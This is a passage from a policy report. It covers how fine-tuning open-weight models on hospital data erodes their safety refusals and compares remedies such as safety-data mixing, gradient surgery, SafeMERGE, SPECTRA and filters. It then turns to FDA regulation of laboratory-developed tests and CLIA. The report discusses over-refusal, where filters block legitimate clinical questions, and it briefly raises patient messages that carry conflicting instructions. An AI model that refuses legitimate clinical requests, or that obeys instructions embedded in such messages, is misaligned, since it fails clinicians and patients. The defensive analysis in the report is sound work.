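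| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 17.5% | 74.6% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 78.4% | 69.5% | 91.7% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 3.3% | 27.1% | 31.9% |
| Aegis, refusals only, balanced by topic | 1.4% | 3.3% | 20.7% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 0.8% | 2.3% | 24.6% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made every model far less safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dataset contains poor examples, and Wang and colleagues used its unsafe answers to train their harmful model. An engineer who downloads a "safety dataset" without reading it could make a model less safe than the hospital's data alone would.

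To find requests that the model currently handles badly, DataRx compares the model's internal activity on its own answer with its activity on the refusal. But keeping the refusals and balancing them by topic worked almost as well with Aegis, and slightly better for Mistral. One engineer could do that in a few days. None of these mixtures changed MedQA accuracy by much more than one percentage point. However, adding more safety data generally made models refuse more harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the engineer would need to test with both.

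### Limiting or correcting each update

A hospital can also limit how far training moves the parameters. The simplest way is to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. When Zhang and colleagues raised it tenfold, all three models they tested lost much more safety but also became more accurate on most tasks. A hospital that chooses its settings by accuracy alone will tend to choose the less safe ones.

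Other methods restrict the direction in which training changes the model, or look for solutions that small changes don't easily upset. Guo and colleagues tried ASAM, a method of the second kind, with full fine-tuning. It cut Qwen's unsafe answers from 63.6% to 32.7% after 100 examples, but didn't help after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tested a constraint to protect refusals while training Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA. Ordinary LoRA left the model answering 33% to 38% of harmful requests. The constraint preserved refusals substantially better but slightly reduced accuracy. These methods need custom training code, whereas one engineer can change a learning rate in a minute.

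Gradient surgery removes only the part of an update that conflicts with safety. Suppose a model has two parameters. The hospital's data would move them by u = (1, −5), while the step that most improves refusals is s = (1, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them gives u·s = 1 − 5 = −4. The negative sign means that u makes refusals worse. Surgery replaces u with

u′ = u − (u·s / s·s) s = (1, −5) − (−4/2)(1, 1) = (3, −3)

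Now u′·s = 0, so to a first approximation the step no longer affects refusals, and it still mostly follows the hospital's data. The algorithm then adds s and moves the parameters by (4, −2), which improves refusals slightly. Without surgery, the move would be u + s = (2, −4), which would still make refusals worse.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient surgery on Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers deliberately replaced 5% to 25% of the training data with harmful examples. On average, surgery cut unsafe answers from 49.3% to 4.2%, while accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.4%. The full method used almost four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary training.

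Surgery is less useful for a hospital than these numbers suggest. When the training data contained no harmful examples, Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict between the two directions, so surgery would have little to remove. Any benefit would come mostly from the safety examples that supply s, which the engineer can add to the training data without surgery. The study also used no medical data.

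### Repairing a model after training

If a test shows that a finished model has stopped refusing unsafe requests, the hospital can train it briefly on refusals. Guo and colleagues reduced unsafe answers to 0% with 10 safety examples after a model had trained on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after it had trained on 5,000. For the Llama models trained with LoRA, none of the three general ability scores fell by more than 0.1 points, but after full fine-tuning one score fell by 10.6. These weren't medical models, but the repair takes so little training that a hospital could try it in an afternoon.

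Merging is another option. A developer usually trains a model on general text first and then trains it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that SafeLoRA subtracts the model's parameters before the second stage from its parameters after it, which roughly shows the directions in which safety training changed them. If an adapter's correction differs too much from those directions, SafeLoRA projects it onto them.

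In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) use the same comparison to find the layers that have drifted. They then blend each one, for example in a 70:30 ratio, with the matching layer of a second adapter trained on refusals. They tested the method on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. The next table shows unsafe answers to one list of harmful requests and accuracy on PubMedQA.

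| Model version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.3% / 74.4% | 14.2% / 73.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no remedy | 23.5% / 78.8% | 20.2% / 78.8% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 11.8% / 78.5% | 13.1% / 79.2% |
| SafeLoRA | 16.7% / 78.3% | 17.1% / 79.1% |
| SafeMERGE | 9.1% / 79.0% | 11.1% / 79.5% |

The merging step runs on an ordinary processor and the code is public, so one capable engineer could use it. But repaired models can refuse more harmless requests, a serious side effect that accuracy scores can miss. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested repaired models on 1,000 harmless instructions. SafeMERGE raised false refusals by 14.4 percentage points in a medical Llama 2 model and by 11.2 in a medical Gemma 2 model. Doctors would soon stop using an assistant that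 refused an extra one in eight ordinary requests.

SPECTRA, a method tested by its own developers, compares the base model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a "refusal direction", r. It then edits one layer of the fine-tuned model, changing the layer's output from h to h + βr. The number β depends on how much of h lies in the patterns typical of harmful prompts, so the output for ordinary prompts should change little. Unsafe answers to harmful medical requests fell from 28.8% to 11.6% for Llama and from 20.0% to 5.4% for Gemma. False refusals rose by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, and scores on two tests of medical knowledge did not change.

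Chhabra and colleagues compared their own method with a rival and tuned its settings for each model, which a hospital would also have to do. I would still put more weight on their false-refusal test than on another accuracy score, because staff would notice false refusals every day.

### Steering and filtering at run time

A hospital can also leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and control it while it runs. Some methods let a second, safer model influence each word. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) found that this can severely impair specialised models. When Qwen3-8B guided a mathematics model, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7%, mostly because the guided model reached the right answer and then kept writing.

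An alternative, CREST, lets the specialised model write a few words, then checks its internal activity for signs of danger. If it finds any, it uses a second model to work out a safer direction and adds that to the first model's activity for the next 50 tokens. This cut the rate of insecure code from a programming model from 18% to 14%. MedGemma already refused 99% of unsafe medical requests, so CREST had little to fix, but it didn't reduce the model's accuracy. Responses took 1.3 times as long. A hospital with one engineer would have to maintain two models and custom code, so simpler remedies make more sense there.

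Filters are easier to install. A filter is a separate model that reads requests or replies and blocks the dangerous ones. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on 1,100 harmful medical questions and 1,000 ordinary clinical ones.

| Filter | Harmful questions blocked (of 1,100) | Ordinary questions blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1,085 | 74 |
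| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 1,063 | 38 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 1,044 | 53 |
| OpenAI moderation | 506 | 2 |

The first three are small enough to run in-house and catch about 95% to 99% of the harmful questions. But almost every question that hospital staff ask is legitimate, so most of the questions these filters block would be legitimate too. If each of the 14,910 conversations at the Brussels hospital had contained one question like those in the test, the three filters would have wrongly blocked about 570 to 1,100 of those questions. Llama Guard blocked one question about which drugs relieve breathing distress in palliative care.

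Filtering also replaces careful answers with bare refusals. On its own, Llama-3.1-8B usually answered harmful questions safely and usefully, scoring 96.2 out of 100. With Llama Guard in front of it, the score fell to 1.3.

An input filter could be dangerous in the 200-bed hospital's message sorter. A patient who writes that they have taken too many pills might trigger it, and that message needs to reach a nurse quickly. If the hospital uses a filter there at all, it should send every blocked message to the top of the queue.

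### Does a narrow use make the problem moot?

A model that can only output "urgent" or "not urgent" can't explain how to steal opioids, so on this view the hospital needn't care whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

This is right about refusals as long as software enforces the limit. The program around the model should accept only those two answers and send anything else to a nurse. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough, since a patient's message could contain a conflicting instruction. If the limit is enforced this way, the hospital can skip most of the remedies above.

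The limit doesn't prevent wrong labels, though, and refusal training isn't designed to fix them. The hospital has to look for them in its own messages, and they become riskier if it later lets the software close "not urgent" messages without a nurse reading them.

The argument also fails when staff start using the model for something else. If the sorter works well and someone asks it to draft replies to patients, the hospital has removed the limit, and any damage to refusals matters again. Training on a narrow task can cause such damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models answered more harmful requests after being trained to give harmless film reviews one of two labels.

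The hospital can easily avoid this by loading the 17-megabyte adapter only for sorting and using the unmodified base model for everything else. This doesn't work if the engineer has permanently merged the adapter into the model, or if the new task needs its own fine-tuning. The narrow-use argument never applied to models like Severance's, which write whole documents.

### What the base-model developer could supply

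Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can't make hospitals use any of these remedies. *TamperBench* (2026) points out that only protections built into the base model come with it. Researchers are working on such protections. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), for example, combines two ways of making a model's safety training harder to undo. But this research mostly aims to stop people who train on harmful data, while a hospital needs safety training that survives ordinary fine-tuning.

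Developers could help most by giving hospitals a safety test suite they can rerun, with the exact prompts, settings and scoring program, and the base model's results. Without a shared suite, whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe can depend on the test. Li and colleagues found that unsafe answers rose from 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 61.2% for its UltraMedical version, while Nakao and Takemoto found that the UltraMedical models were safer than their base models when controlling a robot. Because their questions are sensitive, Li and colleagues plan to share them only with qualified researchers on request, so a small hospital may not be able to get them.

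Developers could also supply a few hundred checked refusals, including medical ones, to mix into training. They know which requests their model handles badly, and the BeaverTails results show what can happen when a hospital has to guess. Publishing the model from before safety training would also help, because SafeLoRA and SafeMERGE use it for comparison.

Finally, a developer could document how much fine-tuning its model can undergo without losing its safety behaviour. It could fine-tune the model with LoRA on 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 examples at several learning rates, and publish the refusal rate for each. Wang and colleagues did something similar for Qwen3-8B, whose safety score fell from about 5 to 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples and to −0.3 after 50,000. Limits based on general text wouldn't guarantee that a model trained on patient messages is safe, so the hospital would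 still have to run the tests. But an engineer could use the limits to choose settings before training, and a hospital that exceeded them would know that the developer had never tested a model changed that much.

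## What was the dispute over laboratory-developed tests, and how did it end?

For about thirty years, FDA and American laboratories disagreed over whether the agency may regulate tests that a laboratory makes for its own use. FDA claimed this power but mostly chose not to use it. In 2024 it issued a rule to start regulating these tests, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and FDA did not appeal. The court ruled for the laboratories because of how Congress had worded two laws, so the ruling doesn't settle whether their tests are good enough.

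A lot of medicine depends on laboratory-developed tests. The Congressional Research Service lists some COVID-19 tests, genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening tests as examples.

### The 1976 device law and CLIA

Congress gave FDA broad power over medical devices in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the simplest devices mainly have to register, keep records and report problems. FDA can set special requirements for riskier devices, and it must approve the riskiest before anyone sells them. A new device belongs to the strictest class unless FDA reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to a suitable device already on the market.

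The 1976 law neither mentions nor exempts tests that laboratories make for themselves. FDA said the law applied to these tests but chose not to enforce it for most of them, a practice called enforcement discretion. The agency explained why in *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the rule that tried to end this practice. In the 1970s, laboratories mostly made small numbers of tests for local patients, often for rare diseases. Specialists did much of the work by hand, and the doctors who used the results worked in the same institution and took part in the patient's care. By 2024, some companies were collecting samples from across the country, testing them in one very large laboratory and using software to interpret the results.

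By these standards, the 200-bed hospital's message sorter resembles a test from 1976 more than a recent one. It serves local patients, and the nurses who act on its labels work in the same building. But it relies on complex software, which is one reason FDA thought LDTs had become riskier.

Congress passed CLIA in 1988, after newspapers reported that some laboratories were rushing through Pap smears and missing cervical cancers. The law put laboratories that test patients' samples under one certification system, which CMS now runs. The system checks how a laboratory operates, including whether it has shown that its own tests measure accurately (analytical validity). It does not check whether those measurements reliably tell a doctor something about the patient's condition (clinical validity), a gap FDA wanted to fill.

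### Drafts and bills that failed

FDA began to claim publicly in the 1990s that LDTs were devices, but it rarely enforced the device rules against laboratories. In October 2014, it published draft guidance that would phase in its requirements over nine years, starting with the riskiest tests. Laboratories objected to the proposed requirements and to FDA's use of guidance instead of a formal rule for such a large change. FDA set the draft aside in November 2016, shortly after the presidential election.

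In August 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes FDA and CMS, announced that FDA could not require laboratories to submit LDTs for review without first issuing a formal rule. The next administration withdrew that policy in 2021.

Members of Congress meanwhile introduced two bills that would have settled the dispute in opposite ways. The VALID Act, introduced in 2020 and again in 2021 and 2023, would have created a new legal category for diagnostic tests, covering both kits sold by companies and tests that laboratories made for their own use. FDA would have reviewed the riskiest tests before use. For many others, a developer could have had FDA certify its methods once, then introduced similar tests without separate reviews. Senator Rand Paul's VITAL Act, introduced in 2020 and 2021, would have left LDTs entirely to CLIA and required the department to report on how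 to modernise CLIA.

The VALID Act came closest to passing. In 2022 its supporters tried to attach it to a bill renewing the fees that fund FDA, and then to the year-end spending bill, but congressional leaders left it out of both. FDA proposed its own rule in October 2023.

### The 2024 rule

The final rule, published on 6 May 2024, added only ten words to the regulations. FDA's definition of diagnostic products already described them as devices, and the new words were "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The practical change came from the accompanying policy, which would have phased out enforcement discretion over four years.

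| Stage | Start date | What FDA would expect from laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 May 2025 | Report harmful test failures and corrections, and keep complaint files |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | Register, list their tests, and follow labelling and research rules |
| 3 | 6 May 2027 | Follow the remaining quality rules, including controls on test design |
| 4 | 6 November 2027 | Submit high-risk tests for review |
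| 5 | 6 May 2028 | Submit moderate-risk tests, and the low-risk tests that need review |

FDA received more than 6,500 comments on its proposal and added several exceptions in response. Tests already on the market would mostly have avoided review and the full quality rules. The Veterans Health Administration and the military could have continued much as before, and tests approved by New York State would not have needed a separate FDA review. FDA also made an exception for hospital laboratories that developed a test for their own patients when no suitable approved test existed. But these exceptions were enforcement discretion too, and FDA reserved the right to change them, so a hospital could later have lost one it relied on.

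FDA estimated that the rule would cost $1.29 billion a year and bring benefits worth $3.51 billion a year, both annualized over 20 years at a 7% discount rate. The estimates ranged from $566 million to $3.56 billion for costs and from $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion for benefits. Most of the benefits came from avoiding harm caused by wrong diagnoses. This is hard to estimate because it depends on how many wrong diagnoses come from bad LDTs, and FDA acknowledged that no reliable inventory of tests on the market existed.

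### FDA's evidence against laboratory tests

FDA's best-known evidence was a 2015 report with 20 case studies of tests that had harmed patients or could have. One was OvaSure, a blood test for ovarian cancer. LabCorp began selling it in 2008 and withdrew it within months, after FDA objected. OvaSure shows how a test can measure accurately and still mislead doctors.

The researchers who developed the test reported that it detected 95.3% of cancers and correctly cleared 99.4% of women without cancer. They also reported that 99.3% of women with a positive result would have cancer, but that is true only if about half of the women tested have it. About 1 in 2,500 older women does. If 100,000 older women took the test, 40 would have cancer and the test would find 38 of them. It would also give false alarms to 0.6% of the other 99,960, or about 600 women. So 38 of 638 positive results, about 6%,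 would be right, and some of the women with false alarms might have their ovaries removed unnecessarily. LabCorp offered the test to women at higher risk, so a larger share of their positive results would have been right, but still far less than 99.3%.

Case studies like this show that bad tests reached patients, but not how common such tests were, because FDA chose cases in which something had gone wrong. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), a professional society, disputed FDA's account of the cases in a published rebuttal.

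COVID-19 gave FDA a less selective sample than the case studies, because laboratories had to request emergency authorisation to offer their tests. FDA examined laboratories' first 125 requests for molecular COVID-19 tests and found design or validation problems in 82 of them (66%). It adds that many laboratories it spoke to during the emergency didn't know what proper validation involved. The sample is better evidence, but the laboratories were working in a hurry on a new virus. A problem in an application also doesn't prove that the test gave wrong results, and the count included no comparison with kit manufacturers.

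New York State runs its own review of LDTs, and its figures come from ordinary times. The state told FDA that more than half of laboratories' original applications had deficiencies that kept it from approving them, including "design flaws, inadequate validation data, and process problems". This suggests outside reviewers often find something to fix. The figure doesn't show how many of the tests would have harmed patients, or how many passed after the laboratory corrected the application.

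FDA also cited a study that directly compared an approved test with the tests that 19 laboratories had made to detect the same cancer mutations. Only 7 of the 19 laboratories reported every mutation correctly. Critics reanalysed the data and raised the number to 8. The College of American Pathologists, which runs outside quality checks for laboratories, argued that the laboratories had performed well.

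The agency's best argument may be about sharing information between laboratories. After several kit makers reported odd results, FDA staff worked out that high doses of biotin, a common vitamin supplement, were interfering with certain blood tests, and the makers redesigned the affected kits. Laboratories had probably made tests with the same fault, but FDA had no list of these tests, so it couldn't warn the laboratories. Even a well-run laboratory that sees a few strange results may never discover the cause by itself.

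### The laboratories' evidence

Laboratories responded with results from proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends them samples with known contents and checks their answers. As HealthDay (2017) reported, Annette Kim of Brigham and Women's Hospital and colleagues used 6,897 of these results to compare LDTs with FDA-approved tests for variants in three cancer genes, BRAF, EGFR and KRAS. Both kinds of test were more than 97% accurate overall.

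A later analysis, *Performance Comparison of Different Analytic Methods*, broke down the same 6,897 results, from 35 samples, by method. Tests that laboratories built without any commercial kit were at least 96.8% accurate for each of the three genes (1,123 of 1,160 results were right for the lowest-scoring gene). Of the 26 commercial kits, 23 were more than 95% accurate. So the best-documented comparison found little difference between tests that laboratories made and tests that they bought.

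Kim and colleagues also found that most laboratories using an approved test had changed its procedure, for example to accept other types of sample. Legally, a laboratory that modifies an approved test has made an LDT. The comparison is therefore less clear, because many of the "approved" results came from modified tests. The finding also shows that laboratories readily adapt a finished product to local needs, much as hospitals do when they fine-tune a base model.

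These results conflict less with the 19-laboratory comparison than they appear to. The proficiency studies count correct answers, while FDA counted laboratories that made no mistakes. If a laboratory has a 97% chance of getting each mutation right and has to report 20 of them, its chance of a perfect score is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A group of good laboratories could therefore produce many imperfect scores.

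Proficiency results also do only a limited amount to defend LDTs in general. They cover three well-studied genes, for which approved tests and reference samples exist, and the laboratories knew that an outside body would check their answers. Most importantly, the studies measure only analytical validity. A laboratory running OvaSure could have scored 100% by measuring the blood proteins correctly, and the test would still have misled most women who got a positive result. The results are good evidence that the laboratories measure accurately, but they don't address FDA's good evidence that some laboratories sell tests whose results mean little.

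The laboratories' other main argument was that patients would lose access to tests. A laboratory that runs a test for a rare disease a few dozen times a year can't earn back the cost of an FDA submission, so it would stop offering the test. FDA accepted this, which is why it made the exception for hospital laboratories when no suitable approved test existed. But the exception didn't cover a specialist laboratory outside a health system that tests patients from many hospitals, and rare-disease testing often works that way. Nobody could say how many tests patients would have lost, because there was no inventory of LDTs.

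Both sides also cited Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud, to support their case. Some commenters told FDA that it had cleared one of the company's tests and that CMS had then dealt with the fraud through CLIA. FDA replied that it had refused to clear the company's other tests and had sent investigators less than two months after clearing the one test. It then alerted CMS, whose inspectors confirmed that the laboratory had broken CLIA rules. If FDA's account is right, the two agencies caught different problems, which is how FDA wanted the system to work for every laboratory.

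### Why the court ruled against FDA

The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), a trade group, sued FDA in May 2024, and AMP sued in August. The courts combined the two cases. On 31 March 2025, five weeks before the first stage of the rule was due to start, Judge Sean Jordan of the Eastern District of Texas ruled for the laboratories. In *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, Papagiannopoulos calls the ruling's implications sweeping for the laboratory industry and for the patients and doctors who depend on it.

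The ruling depended on what Congress meant by "device", and the judge had to decide this without deferring to FDA. For forty years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts had accepted the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable, even when they preferred another. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, about seven weeks after FDA published its rule. A judge must now decide which reading is best. Courts can still give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted early and applied consistently, but since 1976 FDA had not applied the device rules to most LDTs.

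The 1976 law's definition of a device lists instruments, apparatus, implements, machines, contrivances, implants, in vitro reagents (substances used in tests outside the body) and any "other similar or related article". Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those already named. Since everything named in this list is a physical thing that someone can make and sell, Jordan concluded that a device must be a physical product too.

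A laboratory test is different, he reasoned, because it is a service. A doctor orders it, and trained staff examine the patient's sample and report what they found. The laboratory doesn't sell the doctor a product. Its staff use machines and reagents that FDA may regulate as devices, but that doesn't make the test a device, just as using a scalpel doesn't make an operation a device.

FDA replied that it was regulating the test system, meaning the reagents, instruments, software and instructions that together produce a result, and not the work of the people who run it. It argued that a company that sells this combination in a box has made a device, so a laboratory that puts together the same combination has made one too. Jordan rejected this argument, reasoning that FDA could regulate the physical parts that companies sell to laboratories, but that a laboratory that combines those parts under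 its own procedure has not produced a new article for sale.

Jordan also considered CLIA, the 1988 law in which Congress built on a 1967 law to set up a separate system for regulating laboratories. CLIA directly addresses whether their examinations are valid and reliable. If LDTs had been devices since 1976, laboratories across the country would have been breaking the device law every day, and Congress would have built a second system on top of the first without addressing the overlap. Jordan found it much more likely that Congress had treated laboratory services as a separate subject and given them their own regulator.

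FDA argued that CLIA covers how a laboratory works, while the device law covers whether a test is well designed for its purpose. CMS agreed that the two systems complement each other. The argument is persuasive about what patients need, since CLIA doesn't cover clinical validity. But an agency doesn't gain power just because there is a gap in protection, and after *Loper Bright* the agencies' shared view of the law carried much less weight. The failed VALID Act doesn't help either side much, because Congress may have not passed it either because members didn't want FDA to have this power or because some of them thought FDA already had it.

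As FDA had warned, the distinction between a product and a service also makes oversight inconsistent. FDA reviews a cancer test that a company sells as a kit, but not nearly the same test made by a laboratory for its own use, even though a wrong answer poses the same risk to patients.

Jordan vacated the rule, which cancelled it for everyone, not just the groups that had sued, and sent the matter back to the department. A district court's decision doesn't bind other courts, so another judge could in theory read the law differently. For now, this is the only decision on FDA's attempt to regulate LDTs as a whole. A later section discusses how far its reasoning extends to software that a hospital makes for itself.

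### FDA withdraws the rule

FDA let the appeal deadline pass, and on 19 September 2025 it removed the ten words and restored the old text. The College of American Pathologists' *FDA LDT rule rescinded* (2025) described this withdrawal as largely a formality, because the court had already cancelled the rule. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) notes that AABB, an association for blood and biotherapies, had joined a coalition of health care organisations opposing the rule because of its cost and possible effects on innovation and patient care.

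FDA's withdrawal notice, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), estimates the effects of ending the rule, as federal agencies must do for significant actions. FDA took its 2024 figures, adjusted them for inflation, and counted the rule's costs as savings and its benefits as losses. It estimates that without the rule, laboratories and others save $1.44 billion a year and the public loses benefits worth $3.72 billion. FDA's central estimate is therefore that ending the rule costs the country about $2.3 billion a year.

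That figure is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. FDA notes that the ranges for costs and benefits overlap, so the result could also be a net gain for the country, and that the totals leave out any effect on innovation. The new notice provides no new evidence that the rule would have worked.

Oversight of laboratories is now much the same as it was before 2024. They answer to CMS under CLIA, and in some cases to their state or a private accreditor. No federal agency routinely checks an LDT's clinical validity before a laboratory starts using it on patients.

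### The Enhancing CLIA Act

Representative Neal Dunn of Florida, a physician, introduced a bill on 19 May 2026 that would write the court's ruling into law and add new duties for laboratories. According to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, it was the first proposal in Congress on regulating diagnostic tests since the ruling. The bill would keep LDTs outside FDA's authority, unlike the VALID Act, which would have put LDTs and kits in one system under FDA.

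The U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8890, would not treat an LDT as a device, even if the laboratory made it by modifying an approved one. A laboratory could share a test with other qualified laboratories under the same parent company, but FDA would still regulate a test that a company sold to outsiders. The bill applies to examinations of material from the human body and the resulting digital data, so it would not apply to the 200-bed hospital's message sorter, which processes only what patients write.

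Under the bill, starting two years after enactment, a laboratory could use an LDT on patients only if it had reasonable assurance of the test's analytical and clinical validity. Requiring clinical validity would fill the gap in CLIA that FDA had complained about. But the bill sets a low bar for this evidence. A laboratory would need documents that support the test's stated purpose, which could be a clinical study, published papers, case histories or data from routine use. Nobody would have to approve the evidence before the laboratory started testing patients.

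Outside approval would be voluntary. Private reviewers authorized by the government would have 60 days to decide whether a test met the standard. FDA could also act as a reviewer, but it would have to apply the CLIA standard instead of its own device rules. Tests approved by New York State would count as already reviewed. Approval would make it easier for Medicare to cover a test, which would give laboratories a financial reason to seek it.

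Under this review, if a reviewer concluded that a test would probably cause serious harm, the laboratory would get a chance to fix the problem. If it didn't but stopped using the test within 10 days, the reviewer would not tell the government, and the laboratory could take the same test to a different reviewer. This may encourage laboratories to ask for review without fear of punishment, but it has the weakness of hiding failures that other laboratories could learn from.

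The bill's database would make up for some of that. ASCP's *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026), from a society of pathologists and laboratory staff, lists a public database of performance and validation information among the bill's main provisions. Each laboratory would submit the test's purpose, the type of sample it uses and a summary of how well it performs. For a new test that no reviewer had approved, the laboratory would also briefly summarize the evidence for clinical validity. Laboratories would normally submit this within 30 days of first using a new test, and they would have to correct outdated entries within 30 days. With such a list, officials could have found many of the laboratory tests that biotin might affect. But the bill leaves open how much the public would see, and a summary is less useful than the validation data themselves.

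Laboratories would also have to report serious errors. If a wrong result appeared to have caused a death, or posed an immediate threat to public health, the laboratory would have to report it within five days of finding out. It would report other serious harm every quarter.

The government could order a laboratory to stop using a test that didn't meet the standard, but the process could take up to 180 days. It would first need credible evidence of a specific scientific problem. The laboratory would then have 45 days to respond, and officials would have 45 days to review the response. If the problem looked fixable, the laboratory would get another 60 days, followed by up to 30 days for a decision. This procedure wouldn't stop the laboratory from using the test in the meantime, but CMS could act sooner under its other powers if the laboratory put patients in immediate danger.

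The bill requires much less proof than the 2024 rule before a test reaches patients and relies more on finding problems afterwards. That is reasonable for rare-disease tests, which might otherwise disappear. But it protects patients less from a test like OvaSure, because a laboratory could cite a published paper with impressive figures and start selling the test the same day.

ARUP Laboratories (2026), a large laboratory in Utah, was cautiously positive about the bill, and its chief medical officer called it "an intriguing step forward". The bill is unlikely to pass this year. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a policy blog, noted in June that it had no cosponsors and no Senate version, and that Dunn would retire at the end of the year. *H.R. 8890 (119th) Full Analysis*, from the legislation tracker PolicySoup, still listed it in committee at the start of September. If Congress doesn't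 pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and another member would have to reintroduce it.

CMS can also change some of its own rules without waiting for Congress. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* describes a CMS request for public comments on whether to update the CLIA regulations, which took effect in 1992. Among other things, CMS asks how laboratories should validate tests that FDA has not cleared or approved. The request doesn't change any requirements. To change them, CMS would still have to propose a rule and take comments on it.

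## What does CLIA require of a laboratory that makes or changes a test?

Under CLIA, a laboratory that makes or changes a test must measure how well the test performs before reporting any patient's result. The laboratory's director decides how large the study of the test's performance should be, and in most of the country nobody outside the laboratory has to approve it first. CLIA also sets rules for the laboratory as a whole, including who may run it, how staff check their equipment and how often an inspector visits.

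### Certificates and complexity

Any facility in the United States needs a CLIA certificate if it examines material from the human body to diagnose, prevent or treat disease, or to assess someone's health. The 200-bed hospital therefore needs one for its laboratory, but not for its message sorter, because sorting messages doesn't involve examining specimens.

The type of certificate a laboratory needs depends on how complex its tests are. Waived tests are simple ones with little risk of a wrong result, such as a urine dipstick. A clinic that runs only waived tests mainly has to pay a fee and follow the manufacturer's instructions, and inspectors don't routinely visit it. FDA scores other tests from one to three on each of seven criteria, such as how much training the staff need and how much judgement it takes to interpret the result. A total of 12 or less makes the test moderate complexity,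 and a higher total makes it high complexity.

FDA hasn't graded a test that a laboratory makes for itself, so the test counts as high complexity by default. The same applies to a modified test, however simple the original was. If a clinic with a certificate of waiver runs a fingerstick test on a type of sample that the instructions don't mention, it is doing high-complexity testing, which its certificate doesn't allow. In practice, only laboratories that meet the strictest staffing rules may make or change tests.

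### The director and the routine checks

Every laboratory has a named director, who is responsible for its results even after delegating the work. In a high-complexity laboratory, the director must be a physician with laboratory training or experience, or a scientist with a doctorate and board certification. One person may direct up to five laboratories that do non-waived testing, and must visit each at least once every six months. The director must make sure the laboratory has properly studied each test before using it. If CMS revokes a laboratory's certificate, its owner and director can lose the right to run any laboratory for two years, so a director has a strong personal reason to make sure these studies are done properly.

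Quality control catches problems that develop after a test goes into use. On each day of testing, staff normally run control samples with known contents alongside the patients' samples. A test that reports a number needs two controls at different levels, and a test that reports a yes or no needs one positive and one negative control. If a control result is wrong, the laboratory must find out why before reporting patients' results. A laboratory can use its own quality control plan instead if it can justify the plan with a risk assessment.

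Controls can miss an error that affects the controls and the instrument's settings in the same way, so CLIA also requires proficiency testing by an outside body. For most tests covered by this requirement, the body sends five samples three times a year, and the laboratory must get at least four right each time. Staff must treat the samples like patients' samples and may not compare answers with another laboratory before the deadline. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, may have to stop offering the test.

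Proficiency testing is required only for a fixed list of common tests, and many LDTs are not on it. For tests not on the list, the laboratory must check accuracy itself at least twice a year, often by splitting samples with another laboratory. Splitting samples works less well for an unusual test, because there may be no other laboratory that runs it.

About every two years, inspectors visit laboratories that run non-waived tests. State officials usually do this for CMS, but a laboratory can instead choose a private accreditor with deemed status, whose inspections CMS accepts in place of its own. The best known, the College of American Pathologists, accredits more than 8,300 laboratories, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *Revisited* (2026). Its inspectors are staff from other laboratories, who use detailed checklists. CMS reinspects a sample of accredited laboratories to check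 the accreditors' work.

### Verifying a test or establishing its performance

The most important rule for new tests is section 493.1253 of title 42 of the federal regulations, which distinguishes laboratories that use a finished product as its maker intended from laboratories that make or change a test.

A laboratory that introduces an unmodified test that FDA has cleared or approved only has to verify it. According to CustomsMobile's *Standard*, a copy of the regulation checked in February 2026, the laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and reportable range, and must check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. The manufacturer has already done the larger study, so the laboratory is checking that the test works in its building with its staff.

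A laboratory that makes its own test, or modifies a cleared one, has no manufacturer's figures that it can rely on. It must establish the test's performance itself, which adds two characteristics to the list:

- **Accuracy** is how close results are to the true value.
- **Precision** is how much results vary when staff measure the same sample repeatedly.
- **Analytical sensitivity** is the smallest amount of a substance that the test can reliably detect. Doctors also use "sensitivity" for the share of sick people that a test identifies, which is a different thing.
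- **Analytical specificity** is whether the test responds only to the substance it is meant to measure. The laboratory has to look for things that could interfere, such as the biotin that distorted some blood tests.
- **Reportable range** runs from the lowest to the highest result that the laboratory can trust.
- **Reference intervals** are the values to expect in healthy people.

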